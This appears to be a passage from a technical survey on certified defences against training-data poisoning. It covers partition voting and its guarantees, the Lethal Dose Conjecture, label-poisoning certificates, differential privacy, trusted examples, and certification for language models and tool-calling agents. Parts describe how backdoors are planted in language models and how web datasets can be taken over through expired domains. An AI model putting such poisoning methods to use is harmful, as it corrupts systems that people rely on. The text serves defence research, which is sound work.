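A defender can guarantee that a small number of corrupted points won't change a particular prediction, without finding those points or knowing anything about the shape of the clean data. The usual method is to train many models on separate parts of the data and take a majority vote. A corrupted point's distance and direction from the mean then don't matter, because the point can affect only the model trained on its part. However, each model learns from much less data.

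### Partition voting

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced the method for neural networks:

1. Split the training data into k parts by a fixed rule. For images, they add up the pixel values, divide by k and use the remainder as the number of the part.
2. Train one model on each part.
3. Give a new input to every model and output the most common answer. Ties go to whichever class comes first in a fixed order.

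The rule in step 1 must depend only on the point itself. If it used the point's position in a file, one new point at the top could move all the others into different parts. Training must also be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the points in each part and fix the random seed.

Suppose 250 models vote on an email, 160 for spam and 90 for legitimate. At worst, an added point turns one spam vote into a legitimate vote, which cuts the lead of 70 by two. After 35 such changes, the vote is tied at 125. The prediction therefore withstands 35 added points if ties go to spam, and 34 if they go to legitimate. Deleting a point also affects only one part of the training data, but replacing one can affect two, because the old and new versions may belong to different parts. The prediction therefore withstands only 17 replacements.

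The guarantee also applies when the defender's data already contains corrupted points. If there are at most 34 of them, deleting them would leave the clean dataset, and deleting 34 points can't change the prediction. The vote therefore gives the same answer as it would have given with clean data, although that answer may be wrong. This is also true for inputs with a trigger, so if a tennis ball in a photograph would fool models trained on clean data, it will still fool the vote.

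### The price of small parts

Levine and Feizi measured certified accuracy, the share of test images that the vote classifies correctly and that provably withstand a given number of added or deleted training images. The last column shows the number at which certified accuracy falls to 50%:

| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
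| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

No prediction can withstand more changes than half the number of parts. Using more parts raises this limit, but it also makes the models worse and their votes more scattered. With 250 parts, each CIFAR-10 model trains on about 200 images, or 20 per class.

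Later methods obtain stronger guarantees from the same data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each training point to train several models. *Run-Off Election* (2023) adds a second round in which every model chooses between the two leading classes, so models that first voted for other classes still affect the result. With the data split into 50 parts and 32 networks trained on each part, its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 61.5% for up to 10 changes and 47.6% for up to 20. When each network was trained on only 1/250 of the data, the best figures were 48.3% for up to 10 changes and 26.4% for up to 40.

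*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, April 2026) still called partition methods the state of the art against general poisoning. But 20 images are 0.04% of CIFAR-10, and the attacks on spam filters described earlier used 3% poisoned data.

The running example shows the same gap. Suppose we split its two million points into 1,000 parts and train a model on each part that picks the class with the nearer mean. A calculation suggests that the models would classify a typical positive point correctly by about 963 votes to 37, enough to withstand about 460 corrupted points. With 10,000 parts, the vote would withstand about 2,100. Even with a million parts, each containing one point per class, it would withstand only about 18,000, fewer than the adversary's 30,000. The filter can handle all 30,000, but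 only because the defender knows how much clean points vary.

Training a separate network on each part of the data need not take longer than training one network. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) split 1.28 million small ImageNet pictures into 16 parts and made each network a quarter as wide. Training all 16 took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one full-width network, but predictions took six to eight times as long. To estimate roughly how many parts a defender can use, they suggest dividing the size of the dataset by the number of samples the task requires.

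### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

That ratio may also limit every other defence. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, conjectured that if the best learner needs n clean samples to classify an input accurately, no method trained on N points can withstand more than order N/n corrupted ones. For n = 1,000 and N = 1,000,000, the limit would be 1,000, up to a constant factor. The conjecture assumes that the adversary knows the clean distribution and can add and delete points.

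Intuitively, if a learner needs n points and one point in n is corrupted, a random sample of that size contains one corrupted point on average, so the learner can no longer count on the sample being clean.

Wang and colleagues proved matching bounds for two simple tasks, excluding learners that favour certain labels whatever the data say:

- **Memorising unrelated labels.** With m equally common inputs, a learner needs about m samples to see a particular input once. That input appears about N/m times in the training set, so the adversary can relabel every copy by corrupting about N/m points.
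- **Naming perfect clusters.** The data form k perfectly separated clusters, and the learner only has to find out which label belongs to which. This takes order k samples, and swapping the labels of two clusters corrupts about 2N/k points.

The paper also presents Gaussian classes as a proven case, but that evidence is weaker. Let d be the difference between the test point's distances from the two nearest class means, and let Δ be the total variation distance between two Gaussians whose means are d apart. The paper proves that a learner needs at least order k/Δ samples for k classes, and that corrupting a fraction of order Δ/k of the samples defeats any learner. These bounds support the conjecture only if k/Δ samples are also enough. They aren't enough when Δ is small, because telling the two Gaussians apart requires order 1/Δ² samples.

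In the running example, about 1,000 clean points give a 90% chance of classifying a typical positive point correctly, so N/n is about 2,000. But the vote among a million pairs withstands about 18,000 corrupted points, about nine times as many, and this ratio grows without limit as the input approaches the boundary between the overlapping classes. The conjecture therefore appears to fail for inputs near that boundary.

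If the conjecture holds for a task, partition voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. With n points per part there are N/n parts, most of the models are right, and the correct label's lead in the vote is proportional to N/n. A learner that needs less data therefore gives a stronger defence. Wang and colleagues trained the models on more varied altered copies of each image. This roughly doubled the number of corrupted points the vote withstood on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled it on a set of traffic signs, at similar accuracy.

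### Less pessimistic counting

Partition voting counts a model as compromised if its part of the data contains even one corrupted point. This is often too pessimistic, especially if the adversary can change only labels. For label-only attacks, Levine and Feizi's version learns features from all the images without their labels, then splits only the labels among the models. With 1,000 parts, the vote on CIFAR-10 was 89% accurate and withstood a median of 392 changed labels. Most of the improvement over ordinary partition voting comes from assuming that the images are uncorrupted.

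Mohgaonkar and colleagues calculate how many label changes each model can withstand. They use extremely wide networks, in which each training label adds a fixed amount to the score of a test input. With two classes, the attack that needs the fewest changes flips the labels with the largest contributions until the prediction changes, so the defender can count the flips exactly. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, an ensemble trained on 10 parts of the data withstood a median of 219 changed labels, while one trained on 1,000 parts withstood 173. Splitting the data into many parts may therefore be unnecessary when the individual models are already robust. The calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and an adversary who can also choose the images could give each corrupted point a larger contribution.

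For linear classifiers, Gupta and colleagues split the dataset into parts but don't use voting. For each part, they find the fewest labels that a classifier must contradict to misclassify the test input. The sum of these minimums is a lower bound for the whole dataset, because a single classifier that misclassifies the input must contradict at least the minimum number of labels in every part.

Other methods certify one model trained on all the data. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) bounds how far corruption could move the weights during training. According to Mohgaonkar and colleagues, bounds of this kind can become too loose to be useful after a few training steps, especially with more than two classes. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* treats an ordinary training run as an optimisation problem whose solution shows exactly whether a permitted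 attack can succeed. Such problems are NP-hard in general, so the method is difficult to apply to large datasets.

Random noise can also limit the influence of a small group of points. Differential privacy, designed to protect personal records, adds noise so that changing a few records has little effect on the probability of any outcome. If an outcome's probability before the change is at most c times its probability after the change, plus a small amount δ, then an answer with probability p on the original data keeps a probability of at least (p − δ)/c. For p = 0.9, δ = 0.01 and c = 1.65, this is 0.54, so with two classes the answer remains the more likely one. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) adds noise to both training and the test input, which covers an adversary who changes both the training data and the test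 input. Its experiments use only MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### Trusted examples and records of origin

A defender may also know that certain examples are genuine. SAGE, the October 2026 method described earlier, needs only 22 verified images for CIFAR-10: 20 clean ones (two from each class) and two corrupted ones.

When Han and colleagues picked the clean examples at random instead of balancing the classes, SAGE removed between 1,500 and 2,200 clean images, up from about 200. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it found only 126 of 250 corrupted images, though this still reduced the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%. SAGE comes with no guarantee, and Han and colleagues didn't test what happens if a corrupted image is mistaken for a clean one, or if an adversary makes the corrupted images less alike.

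Further training on trusted data can weaken a backdoor already in a language model, though some backdoors survive it. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes a case in which training on clean examples completely removed a backdoor triggered by headlines about future events.

Records of where data came from are useful only if the same people still control the source. Han and colleagues cite work by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showing that an adversary could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a web dataset of about 400 million images, by buying expired domains that the dataset linked to. The web addresses would have stayed the same, so a list of them wouldn't have revealed the change in control.

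Records can also improve partition voting. If all the data from one website go into the same part, an adversary who controls that website can change only one vote, however many pages they add. Wang and Feizi's Temporal Aggregation instead groups data by collection date, which gives guarantees against attacks that start too late or don't last long enough.

### What each defence assumes

| Basis of the defence | What the defender must assume | What the defender gets | What can go wrong |
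|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry of the clean data | Limited variation and a small corrupted share | A bound on the error of a mean or on the average loss | Clean data vary more than expected |
| A count of corrupted points | Fewer corrupted points than the vote withstands | The same prediction as with clean data | The adversary adds more points |
| Trust in a source | Correct verification or records | Better detection, or a limit on each source's votes | A corrupted example passes inspection, or a source changes hands |

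The filter and the minimax certificate both rely on geometry and can tolerate a fixed share of corrupted data, so the number of corrupted points they can tolerate grows with the dataset. Partition voting can do the same only if the defender splits the data into more parts as the dataset grows.

A limit on the number of corrupted emails is hard to justify for a spam filter, because one person can send thousands. Limiting the number of corrupted senders is more realistic, but then the defender has to trust the records that identify senders.

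### Certification for large models

Text is harder to certify than a class label because changing one word can change everything after it, and many changes are harmless. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) therefore distinguishes between guaranteeing that the output stays the same and guaranteeing that an adversary can't produce a particular harmful output. Suppose 20 models vote on the next word, and 12 choose one word, 6 choose another and 2 choose a harmful one. An adversary can put the second word ahead by changing four votes, but would have to change six to make the harmful word win.

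They tested the weaker guarantee on an agent that calls software tools, fine-tuning a separate copy of a one-billion-parameter model on each of 500 parts of the data, with 100 examples per part. The vote among these copies chose the right tool in 67% of cases, compared with 40% before fine-tuning. In the median case, an adversary would have to corrupt at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the fine-tuning data, to produce a different valid call. Each answer took 150 seconds on one graphics processor instead of 0.3 seconds, though running the models in parallel would remove most of the delay.

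Guarantees for open-ended answers are much shorter. Ghitu and Wicker also trained models with one to four billion parameters on human preference data split into 20 parts. Ordinary voting guaranteed about the first six tokens against one corrupted example, and on average less than one token against nine. Voting did better in practice than its guarantees. When they corrupted 10% of the preference data with an existing attack, which wasn't designed to defeat a vote, voting cut the attack's highest success rate from 49% to 6%.

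These guarantees cover only the data used after pretraining. All 500 tool-calling models started from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor planted in that model could affect every vote. To withstand the 250 corrupted documents that Souly and colleagues used, a developer would need at least 501 separately pretrained models, even if all of them voted the same way. Splitting 260 billion tokens among them would give each about 520 million. At the same ratio of tokens to parameters, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters instead of 13 billion.
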